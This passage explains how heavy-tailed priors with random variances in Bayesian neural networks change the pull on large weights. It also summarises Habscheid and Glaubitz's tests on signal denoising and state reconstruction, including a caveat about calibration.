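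The random variances also make training easier. The algorithm alternates between training the weights, with a separate penalty for each variance, and updating the variances with a formula. For a single weight $\theta$ with a standard Cauchy prior, the update is $\psi = (1 + \theta^2)/4$, and the penalty pulls the weight towards zero with strength $\theta/\psi$. The pull is 2 for a weight of 1 but only 0.4 for a weight of 10, so a large weight can stay large if the data support it. Under a Gaussian prior, the pull on a weight of 10 would be ten times as strong as the pull on a weight of 1.

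Habscheid and Glaubitz tested the method on removing noise and blur from signals and on reconstructing the state of a physical system with abrupt changes. They report that its predictions were more accurate and less overconfident than those of networks with Gaussian or Cauchy priors. The Cauchy prior already has very heavy tails, which suggests that heavy tails alone were not enough. The shared variances and the training method may have contributed more. They computed uncertainty from a deep ensemble of MAP estimates, so the results do not show whether an accurately sampled posterior under the same prior would be calibrated.
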